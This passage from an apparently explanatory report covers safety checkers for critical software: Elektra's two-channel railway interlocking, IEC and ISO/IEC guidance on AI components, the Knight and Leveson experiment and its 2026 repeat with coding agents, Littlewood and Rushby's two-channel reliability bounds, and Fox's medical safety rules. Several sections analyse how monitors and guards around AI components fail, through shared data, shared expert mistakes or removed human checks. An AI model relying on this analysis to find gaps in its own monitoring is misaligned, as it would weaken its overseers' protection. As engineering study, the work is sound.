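Adding a rule is also safe in that it cannot permit a command the old rules blocked, whereas a new rule in the backpack program could change what the others did. A bad new rule in Elektra can only stop trains unnecessarily, and signallers would soon complain about it. A missing or overly lenient rule is much harder to notice, because trains run normally until there is an unsafe command that it should have blocked.

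This advantage depends on what the channel does when a rule reports nothing. If it allows every command that no rule has blocked, a misspelled rule that never matches counts as approval, as it did in the backpack program. The same happens if the engine releases a command before it has finished checking it. A safer design requires every rule to report that it has run and found the command acceptable. If any report is missing when a time limit expires, the channel blocks the command and the signal stays red.

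The small size of the task also helps. An interlocking deals with a limited set of objects, mainly signals, points, track sections and routes, each of which has only a few states. MYCIN's developers, by contrast, could never be sure that they had recorded everything relevant about infections. Experts can review 100 to 200 fixed rules one by one. Because a rule can contain variables, it can apply to every signal at a station, so a larger station does not necessarily need more rules.

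It does need more data, and an error in that data may affect both channels. As Bellini and colleagues point out, railway systems depend on the track layout of each site, and the rules differ between countries. Suppose the plan of the invented station omits a connection from a freight siding to platform 2. If both channels use that plan, neither accounts for freight trains entering the platform from the siding. Both then approve a route where trains could collide, even if all the safety channel's rules are correct. Both channels would also be wrong if faulty equipment reported an occupied track as empty. Engineers can reduce the risk by preparing the layout data twice from the original drawings, and by using separate sensors where a false reading would be dangerous.

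### What 15 interlockings can establish

The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989. By 1995, according to Kantz and Koza, about 15 were running and the company was installing more. This shows that a railway could use the two-channel design in daily service, but it is much weaker evidence about rare and dangerous failures.

A standard calculation shows how much weaker. To claim that some kind of failure occurs at a rate below $p$ per year, with confidence $C$, an operator needs roughly

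$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

years of operation without such a failure. For a rate below one in 100 years at 95% confidence, $n$ is 300 years. Even if all 15 interlockings had opened on the first day of 1989, they would have accumulated fewer than 100 years between them by the time Kantz and Koza presented their paper in June 1995. For a rate below one in 100,000 years at 99.9% confidence, $n$ is about 690,000 years. IEC gives both figures in its guidance on software that has proved itself in use, but it applies them to failures that are not safety-related. As a separate condition, it requires that no safety-related failure has occurred.

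IEC adds that the specification must have stayed unchanged during that time, so a revised interlocking cannot simply use its predecessor's record. A railway could not reach such figures by waiting, so the case for the safety channel has to rest mainly on its design and on the verification of its rules.

Elektra remained on sale long afterwards. Thales' product page for a range of interlockings, *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, lists it as LockTrac 6131 ELEKTRA, suitable for an interlocking of any size. Thales still describes "two different software channels" but does not say how it programs either one. It lists the system as SIL 4, the strictest of four safety integrity levels, and as approved under the standards of CENELEC, the European body responsible for the railway software standard EN 50128 and its successor, EN 50716.

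The company's Austrian engineers also continued to value diversity. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer describe a railway computing platform that dates from 2001 and was in use in more than twenty countries. They planned to give its next generation more support for diverse software and hardware, so that it could stay as safe when the underlying technology changed.

### What functional-safety standards accept

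Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. IEC 61508, the general standard for it, treats a safety bag as an established technique, but the safety bag must itself be verified. Its hardware and software must meet the safety integrity level that the application requires. For a rule-based safety bag, this would have to include the inference engine as well as the rules. A safety bag reduces verification work because it is a smaller program than the channel it monitors, so the benefit disappears if it grows as complicated as that channel.

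IEC lists artificial intelligence separately from the safety bag, under "artificial intelligence fault correction". The entry describes AI-based systems that forecast faults, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. A note refers readers to negative recommendations about the technique in part 3 of the standard. Yet IEC's only reference for the safety bag is a conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

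The two entries are easier to reconcile by looking at what the software does rather than the language it was written in. A program that corrects a fault has to find the right value or action, and a wrong choice may endanger the equipment, whereas a program that blocks a command only has to detect that something may be wrong. IEC similarly says that a safety-related system should normally discard damaged data rather than repair it. Elektra's prototype used an AI language to block commands, so it was much closer to the safety bag than to fault correction.

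A newer technical report, TR 5469, deals with AI directly. ISO/IEC published it in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report notes that mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers guidance and an example of how to classify AI components, but does not automatically approve any of them.

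In this scheme, engineers consider how well they can verify the technology and how much it affects safety. They place a component in Class I if existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review it, and in Class II if it needs additional methods. For Class III components, no known methods are sufficient. Usage levels run from A1, for AI that can make automatic decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, for AI that is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

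Elektra's prototype would probably belong at level A1 because it could stop a train without human approval, and in Class I because engineers could review its explicit rules like other software. A neural network that did the same job would have equal influence, but according to the technical report, deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the report, Ladkin (2024) writes that how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use is an open question.

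Designers can put such a component in the main channel and keep the checker conventional. The technical report describes several ways to do this. In one, a monitor can switch to a back-up built without AI, which may simply turn off the power. In another, a "safety cage" restricts the AI to a range of safe outputs. The monitor may also use AI, but its developers then have to justify how independent it is of the system it monitors.

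The technical report also warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter. At the invented station, a rule that allowed only one train to move at a time would be easy to verify, but it would leave a scheduling program with almost nothing to decide.

The quality of the main channel still matters when the checker is separate. The technical report's example of level C, one step above D, is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. Consider a checker that misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the main channel proposes an unsafe command once every ten years, one gets through every 10,000 years on average. If a new main channel proposes one every day, one gets through about every 2.7 years with the same checker. Both figures assume that the checker is no more likely to miss the main channel's mistakes than any other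 unsafe command.

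## The Knight and Leveson experiment: whether separately built programs fail independently

A checker that misses one unsafe command in 1,000 may make accidents less than 1,000 times rarer, because it may be worst at catching the mistakes that the main program makes. Suppose the main program and the checker each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to respond correctly. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but only if the failures are independent, meaning that one program's failure does not change the chance that the other fails on the same demand.

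Engineers can often assume that hardware parts fail independently, because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. A NASA report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that this does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design faults. By the mid-1980s, designers were nevertheless relying on pairs of separately written programs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and two controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between them turned the signals red. Other engineers favoured N-version programming, in which a voter takes the majority answer from several separately written programs.

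### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It received simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision.

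Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different 200 for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They ran the accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

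Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

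$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The probability of a joint failure is therefore $P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. For a million inputs, this predicts about 127 joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Their test statistic, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

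Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. In fact, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

The students made similar mistakes even though they had not copied from each other, and about half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. One condition required the programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle and zero when it is at an end. More than one student remembered only one of these two cases. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest,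 the answers were surprisingly similar.

### Criticisms and later experiments

Most of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and the use of classroom programmers, and conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The programmers in his group's experiments at UCLA were also students. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Joseph considered 200 acceptance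 tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson explained that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened the programs for the experiment.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the task was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, while the one in their own six-program experiment was 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were small by industrial standards, and that the longer specification left programmers fewer choices because it prescribed many of the algorithms.

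The critics' main evidence was that the UCLA experiment had found very few identical faults. This does not show that failures were independent, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included Kelly did test for independence, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. It reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, which is the best answer to the claim that Knight and Leveson's result came from poor methods. Neither experiment used professional programmers, who might share fewer or more faults.

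Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. They defended this by arguing that a system without a correct majority cannot provide its service. On the Gothenburg railway, however, two different wrong answers would have turned the signals red, which is usually safe. The count of joint failures can therefore overstate the danger in a system that enters a fail-safe state whenever its programs disagree.

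In Knight and Leveson's data, voting removed most of the failures. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. If failures had been independent, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001, so voting left over 30 times as many failures as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra programs are useless, but they recommended waiting for more evidence before using the method in systems where failure could endanger lives.

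In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Using many different models, they obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages. In a million tests, 27 of the programs never failed, but the other 21 had 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Programs from different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

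The most common fault was in the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the given radius is 6, the faulty programs give the wrong answer.

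Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other programs could easily outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173, so voting was a much smaller improvement over a typical program. Ron and colleagues also found the specification ambiguous about how to compare angles, whereas Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification.

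### Demands of unequal difficulty

Programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on demand $x$. Two teams working separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all demands gives

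$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on a demand with probability $(E[\theta])^2$. Joint failures are more frequent than this unless the variance of $\theta$ is zero, which happens only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each program fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each program then fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ overall. But both fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$, which is ten times the 0.000001 expected if failures were independent. When one program fails, the demand must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 1%.

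The more the failures are concentrated in a few demands, the less a second program helps:

| Share of demands that are hard | Failure rate on hard demands | Overall failure rate of each program | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An engineer who measures only each program's overall failure rate cannot tell which row applies, and in the last row the second program provides no benefit.

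Using different methods can help. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in different ways, so that demands that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. For channels A and B, the probability of joint failure becomes

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both. If each channel has its own hard 10% and the two sets overlap only by chance, 1% of demands are hard for both, and the joint failure rate falls to $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in a million. If the sets do not overlap at all, the channels never fail together.

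Nobody knows the covariance for a real pair of programs. Engineers could test the pair directly, but they would need about three million realistic demands without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than once in a million demands. Aircraft systems need much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software of that kind.

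### A channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University London, worked on the assessment problem in the early 1990s and saw that, because the secondary system was so simple, engineers might estimate the probability that it contained any fault at all rather than how often it would fail.

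Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to use that estimate. By "perfect" they mean that a channel will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. Therefore

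$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{A fails, B fails, B is imperfect}) \le P(\text{A fails, B is imperfect}).$$

The inequality makes the worst possible assumption about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The right-hand side is

$$P(\text{A fails} \mid \text{B is imperfect}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is

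$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}.$$

This happens to equal the result for the hard demands above, but it does not depend on knowing which demands are hard.

The product is valid because $p_B$ describes B as a whole. If B fails on a particular demand, engineers have reason to think that the demand is hard and that A is more likely to fail on it too. But knowing only that B contains a fault somewhere gives them no information about the demand that has just arrived, so with $p_A$ already fixed, the chance that A fails on that demand remains $p_A$.

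In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project went badly, with $p_A = 0.0019$ and $p_B = 0.019$, and that it went well, with $p_A = 0.0001$ and $p_B = 0.001$. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is about $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly twice the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later took up this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One solution, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-3}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-5}$.

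### Evidence for a 1% chance of imperfection

Testing can support the figure for A. About 3,000 test demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests resemble real use and the engineers can recognise a wrong answer.

Evidence for B is harder to turn into a number. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs a given development process might produce. The probability of imperfection is the share that contain a critical fault. To show by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that this probability is below 1%, a manufacturer would need about 300 comparable channels that had all proved perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how far experience with similar earlier systems can support such a claim.

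Most of the evidence has to come from channel B itself. Engineers can keep B very simple, formally specify what it must prevent, and use a computer to check a proof that the program meets the specification. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists ways such verification can go wrong and proposes how much weight an assessor should give each. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing them. If B fails even one test during its final evaluation, it is certainly imperfect, and they say the engineers must replace it.

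### Shared mistakes and false alarms

A proof that B meets its specification is little help if the specification is wrong and A's developers relied on it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such common causes by adding a probability $C$ that both channels are certain to fail:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

They suggest $10^{-5}$ as a cautious value for $C$ in a well-designed system. With $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice $C$. Cutting the probability that B is imperfect a hundredfold, to $10^{-4}$, would reduce the bound only to about $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from the shared cause. Shared sensors are another such cause, and so is any program that translates the input for both channels. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*,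 recommend simple, well-verified guards around machine-learning components, but point out that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to detect other vehicles.

An Airbus A340 had a common-cause failure of this kind in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Of the aircraft's two fuel-control computers, the one judged healthier was in charge. It was calculating the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the flight-warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy had put the wrong one in charge and suppressed the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem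 much earlier.

The bound also covers only failures to act. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so missing a danger requires both to fail, but a fault in B may cause an unnecessary shutdown even if A works perfectly. If false alarms are dangerous, the monitor may need a much smaller probability of imperfection for false alarms than for missed dangers. Littlewood and Rushby give $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, respectively, as examples.

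A monitor that works as specified can still raise a harmful alarm. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as evidence of faulty data and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the main instrument displays the pilots needed for the recovery.

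### A checker built from the same expert's knowledge

Suppose the developers of a load planner get its rules from one loadmaster and also ask him what the checker should test. He tells them to check that the aircraft balances at rest, forgetting that the balance changes as the vehicles roll to the ramp. The checker would then approve the invented airdrop plan described earlier, which balances at rest but becomes unsafe when the first vehicle reaches the edge of the ramp.

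The developers may have a flawless proof that the checker applies the loadmaster's condition. It is still imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because it can allow a critical failure. Suppose the planner fails once in 1,000 demands and 10% of those failures come from mistakes that the loadmaster passed on to both programs. Joint failures then occur at a rate of at least

$$0.1 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-4},$$

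which is ten times the $10^{-5}$ that a 1% chance of imperfection seemed to promise. No amount of further work on the checker's code will reduce it. If the loadmaster also judges the test results, he will accept the plans that reflect his own mistake, and even the measured failure rate of one in 1,000 will be too low.

The developers can avoid this by taking the checker's condition from the aircraft's technical documents and the laws of mechanics, much as a safety bag like Elektra's starts from its own list of dangers. Developers cannot do this where the expert's judgement is the only description of a right answer, as in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their radar signatures. They then have no good reason to assume that $p_B$ is small, however simple the checker is.

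Such a checker can still catch mistakes that the expert did not make, just as a lookup table for the backpack would have caught the error that depended on rule order.

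## Cancer treatment advice: safety rules applied to the system's own recommendations

Oncologists do not know the best treatment for many cancers, so they enter patients in clinical trials to compare treatments. They know much more about how each drug can injure a patient. A program that advises on chemotherapy could use this knowledge to check its own recommendations, even when nobody knows which treatment is best. John Fox joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London in 1981 to work on medical AI, and he and his colleagues developed programs of this kind.

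### Soundness and safety

Fox argued that a medical expert system should be both sound, meaning that it reasons validly from the knowledge it holds, and safe, meaning that its advice does not expose patients to avoidable harm. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, explain that a system working exactly as its designers intended can still give bad advice, for example if it does not allow for an unusual combination of illnesses or a shortage of resources at a particular hospital.

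Suppose a rule base contains the correct rule that the antibiotic gentamicin works against a certain infection. The system finds that a patient has this infection and recommends gentamicin. Its reasoning is valid, but the patient is also receiving cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys, and gentamicin can make that damage worse.

Fox wanted systems to reason about such hazards as well as about treatments. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) lists what this would require. A decision system should cope with poor data, change its goals as circumstances change, and be able to examine its own options, assumptions and methods. After an error, people should be able to find out why it happened, and a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the system where practical. Fox considered classical decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected value, too inflexible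 to handle unanticipated events without close human supervision.

In the early 1990s Fox set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). It aimed to produce a general design for programs that people could trust at least as much as a competent human doing the same job, as he told Muehlhauser (2014) in *John Fox on AI safety*. Its partners included Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which was interested in assessing safety-critical software, and a law firm interested in who would be liable when it failed. Fox and Subrata Das later published a book on the approach, *Safe and Sound* (2000). The approach combined techniques from knowledge-based systems and software engineering with logic programming and AI planning, according to Fox (2001) in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*.

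### General rules from cancer protocols

RED's researchers were also building OaSiS, a prototype adviser for cancer clinics. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes how, before implementing OaSiS, they reviewed the safety precautions in cancer protocols, the detailed written treatment plans for clinical trials. A single clinic might use as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. The researchers analysed many protocols, discussed them with clinical and pharmacy staff, and looked for general principles behind the individual precautions.

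Most of the precautions exist because chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow and damages the lining of the gut. A patient with too few white blood cells can die of an infection, and one with too few platelets can bleed to death. A dose that works well against the tumour is usually close to one that threatens the patient's life.

A protocol states its precautions drug by drug. Hammond and colleagues replaced the names of drugs and side effects with variables, and gave four of the resulting rules in detail:

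| General rule | Example |
|---|---|
| If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, add a compatible treatment that helps prevent it | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting |
| If a necessary treatment is hazardous when carried out incorrectly, warn the staff | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
| Do not add a treatment that makes a hazardous effect of a necessary one worse or more likely, if there is an alternative that does not | Avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards |
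| Do not add a treatment that makes a necessary one less effective, if it is unnecessary or has an alternative | Replace aspirin with indomethacin for patients on interferon alpha-2a |

The first two rules add precautions to a treatment plan. The last two check changes to it, because OaSiS let clinicians modify its recommendations. A safer alternative would have to replace an unsuitable change.

These rules are useful only with specific facts about drugs, because a general rule about careful preparation doesn't specify which drugs a nurse should shake. For example, the hormone drug medroxyprogesterone acetate must be shaken well before use, but GM-CSF, which stimulates white blood cell production, must not be shaken.

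Being cautious about side effects can also be a mistake. One precaution in the review is that doctors should not treat a high level of bilirubin in the blood as a reason to reduce the dose of etoposide, a cancer drug. A program that lowered the dose after every abnormal blood test would weaken the treatment needlessly. Hammond and colleagues were not yet sure how best to represent precautions like this one, which prohibit a particular argument.

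### Applying a rule to a patient

The third rule can be written formally. Let $b$ be a necessary treatment, $a$ the proposed addition, $a'$ a possible alternative to it, and $e$ a side effect. The rule prohibits $a$ during $b$ if, for some $e$,

$$\text{causes}(b,e) \land \text{hazardous}(e) \land \text{worsens}(a,e) \land \exists a'\,[\text{alternative}(a',a) \land \neg\,\text{worsens}(a',e)].$$

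Consider an invented patient whose first course of cisplatin has already reduced his kidney function. On the second day of his next course he develops a fever, and the system proposes gentamicin for a suspected infection. It then checks the proposal:

| Condition | Fact in the knowledge base | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The existing treatment is necessary | Cisplatin is the main drug in his protocol | Yes |
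| It causes some effect | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys | Yes |
| The effect is hazardous | Kidney damage can be permanent | Yes |
| The new drug worsens the effect | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys | Yes |
| A suitable alternative exists | Ceftazidime treats the infection without this effect | Yes |

The rule prohibits gentamicin, and the last condition has already identified a replacement.

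The patient's kidney test played no part in this decision. The rule would also have prohibited gentamicin if his kidneys had been healthy, which is sensible during cisplatin treatment. But if the fever had begun three weeks later, the rule would not have applied, because he would no longer have been receiving cisplatin. His kidneys could still have been damaged. To protect him then, the rule has to refer to his condition at time $t$:

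$$\text{present}(e,t) \land \text{hazardous}(e) \land \text{worsens}(a,e) \land \exists a'\,[\text{alternative}(a',a) \land \neg\,\text{worsens}(a',e)].$$

If this holds, the system should not recommend $a$ at time $t$.

Hammond and colleagues recognised that time was a problem. They first wrote the last two rules of the table as integrity constraints, conditions that a database must satisfy whenever it is changed. These could reject an unsuitable treatment but could not represent the order of treatments and side effects, or what a doctor is obliged or permitted to do. They therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic. Their operators expressed whether an action is safe, authorised, obligatory or preferable to another, whether the system can recommend it, and when it takes place.

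They could translate statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation back into first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties. In general they could not do this for statements about obligation or preference, which a system needs to choose between two harmful options.

### Where safety rules act in PROforma

Fox's group developed PROforma, a language for describing medical decisions and procedures that a computer can carry out. A PROforma program is built from four kinds of task. Enquiries request information, actions carry out steps such as injections, decisions choose between options, and plans group other tasks together. Tasks can have conditions for starting and stopping. For example, a cisplatin plan could start only if kidney function is adequate and stop if kidney function later falls too low.

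Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010), in *Delivering clinical decision support services*, divide a decision into five steps. For the invented patient they would be:

1. Set a goal, which is to treat the infection.
2. Find the options, which are gentamicin and ceftazidime.
3. Collect arguments for and against each option.
4. Compare the options.
5. Commit to one of them, considering its merits and other criteria such as safety.

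Suppose each argument counts for one point. Gentamicin has three arguments in its favour: it works against the likely bacteria, the ward has it in stock, and the patient has tolerated it before. It has one argument against it, the risk to his kidneys. Ceftazidime has only one argument in its favour, that it works. Gentamicin therefore wins by two points to one, and convenience helps outweigh the risk to the kidneys. A safety condition at the fifth step removes gentamicin whatever its score, so the system recommends ceftazidime.

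Such a condition blocks an option much as a rule in Elektra's safety channel blocks a command. But Elektra's channel is separate, whereas this condition uses the same drug data as the rest of the system. If nobody recorded that gentamicin can damage the kidneys, the system has neither the argument against the drug nor the reason to block it.

Modgil and Fox, in *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, describe a more separate arrangement, in which a specialised "guardian" program exchanges arguments with other programs about whether their actions are safe. This could catch faulty reasoning, but not a gap in drug data that the programs share. Fox and Thomson suggest that a guardian should also intervene if nobody has acted on a known hazard. A rule that only blocks bad recommendations cannot do this, because when nobody acts there is nothing to block.

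People often provide a further check. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a system for patients with high blood pressure. Pharmacies measure the patients' blood pressure, and the system recommends further monitoring or a change of medication to a practitioner, who has the authority to change the prescription. *From decision support systems to autonomous agents* (Fox and Khan) warns that developers could remove this human check with little more than "a flick of a switch", because PROforma can also carry out decisions without supervision. The system's safety conditions would then have to catch the errors without the practitioner's help.

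### The LISA evaluation

LISA (Leukaemia Intervention Scheduling and Advice) is a web-based adviser for treating acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children. Fox helped evaluate it. Doctors adjust the chemotherapy doses every week during the long continuation phase of treatment, using current and earlier blood counts (Bury, Hurt and colleagues, 2005, *LISA*). The procedure is complicated, and a child may receive the wrong dose if the prescriber is inexperienced or cannot easily find the earlier counts. LISA brings the records together, proposes doses and explains its proposals.

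Bury, Hurt and colleagues (2004), in *A quantitative and qualitative evaluation of LISA*, tested the system with 36 clinicians whose experience with the disease varied. Each chose doses for eight simulated cases, four with LISA and four with the usual paper records and guidance. Because every clinician used both methods, differences in skill between clinicians alone could not explain a difference between the methods. A later review, *Application of biomedical informatics to chronic pediatric diseases*, lists LISA among the systems that reduced errors in chemotherapy doses.

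This is useful evidence that LISA helps clinicians, but 144 decisions on eight simulated cases are too few to show that dangerous errors are rare. The evaluation also provides little evidence about general safety rules. LISA covers one phase of treatment for one disease, so its developers could consider each hazard individually, and they found fairly simple safety techniques sufficient.

More ambitious systems had a weaker record in clinical trials. Fox and colleagues classified the systems covered by Garg and others' review of 100 trials. Of the 41 systems that provided monitoring, alerts or reminders, 30 (73%) showed significant clinical benefits. Only two of the seven (29%) that helped to frame and make decisions showed such benefits, and none of the trials involved a system that managed complex care over time. Seven systems are too few for a reliable comparison, and Fox and colleagues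 attributed the difference to developers' lack of experience with complicated systems. PROforma's own developers counted eight trials that had measured the quality or effectiveness of care, and all eight found significant improvements. These results are averages, so they do not establish a limit on how bad the worst advice can be.

### Verifying a medical guideline

Developers can find some errors before a trial by translating a guideline into precise rules and checking every case. Suppose an invented guideline sets the weekly dose from two blood counts, platelets and neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), both in billions per litre:

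- Stop treatment if neutrophils are below 0.5 or platelets are below 50.
- Give half the dose if neutrophils are at least 0.5 but below 1.0, and platelets are at least 50.
- Give the full dose if neutrophils are at least 1.0 and platelets are at least 100.

There are infinitely many possible pairs of counts, but the rules treat them in only nine different ways:

| | Platelets below 50 | Platelets 50 to under 100 | Platelets 100 or more |
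|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutrophils below 0.5** | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| **Neutrophils 0.5 to under 1.0** | Stop | Half dose | Half dose |
| **Neutrophils 1.0 or more** | Stop | No rule | Full dose |

The table shows that a child with 1.2 billion neutrophils and 80 billion platelets per litre gets no recommendation. A reader might easily miss this gap because each rule looks reasonable on its own. If the guideline is revised to give such a child half the dose, a computer can check all nine cases again and prove that every pair of counts leads to exactly one recommendation. It can also prove that no child with either count below its upper limit receives the full dose.

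Rules about how treatment changes from week to week are harder to verify. For example, if a child must restart at half the dose after a break, the proof has to cover every possible sequence of weeks. Developers can use an invariant for this, as Rushby did for the grocery bags.

The proof does not establish that the limits are medically right. Fox and Thomson explain that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base to be clinically complete or objectively correct, because evidence changes and experts interpret it differently. They recommend automatic checks for gaps and contradictions, and they also want competent people to read the rules and test them on standard cases.

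### Do general safety rules cover unforeseen situations?

A European research proposal listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the safety rules of Hammond and colleagues as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards. This is partly right, because a general rule can detect a dangerous combination of drugs that nobody has considered.

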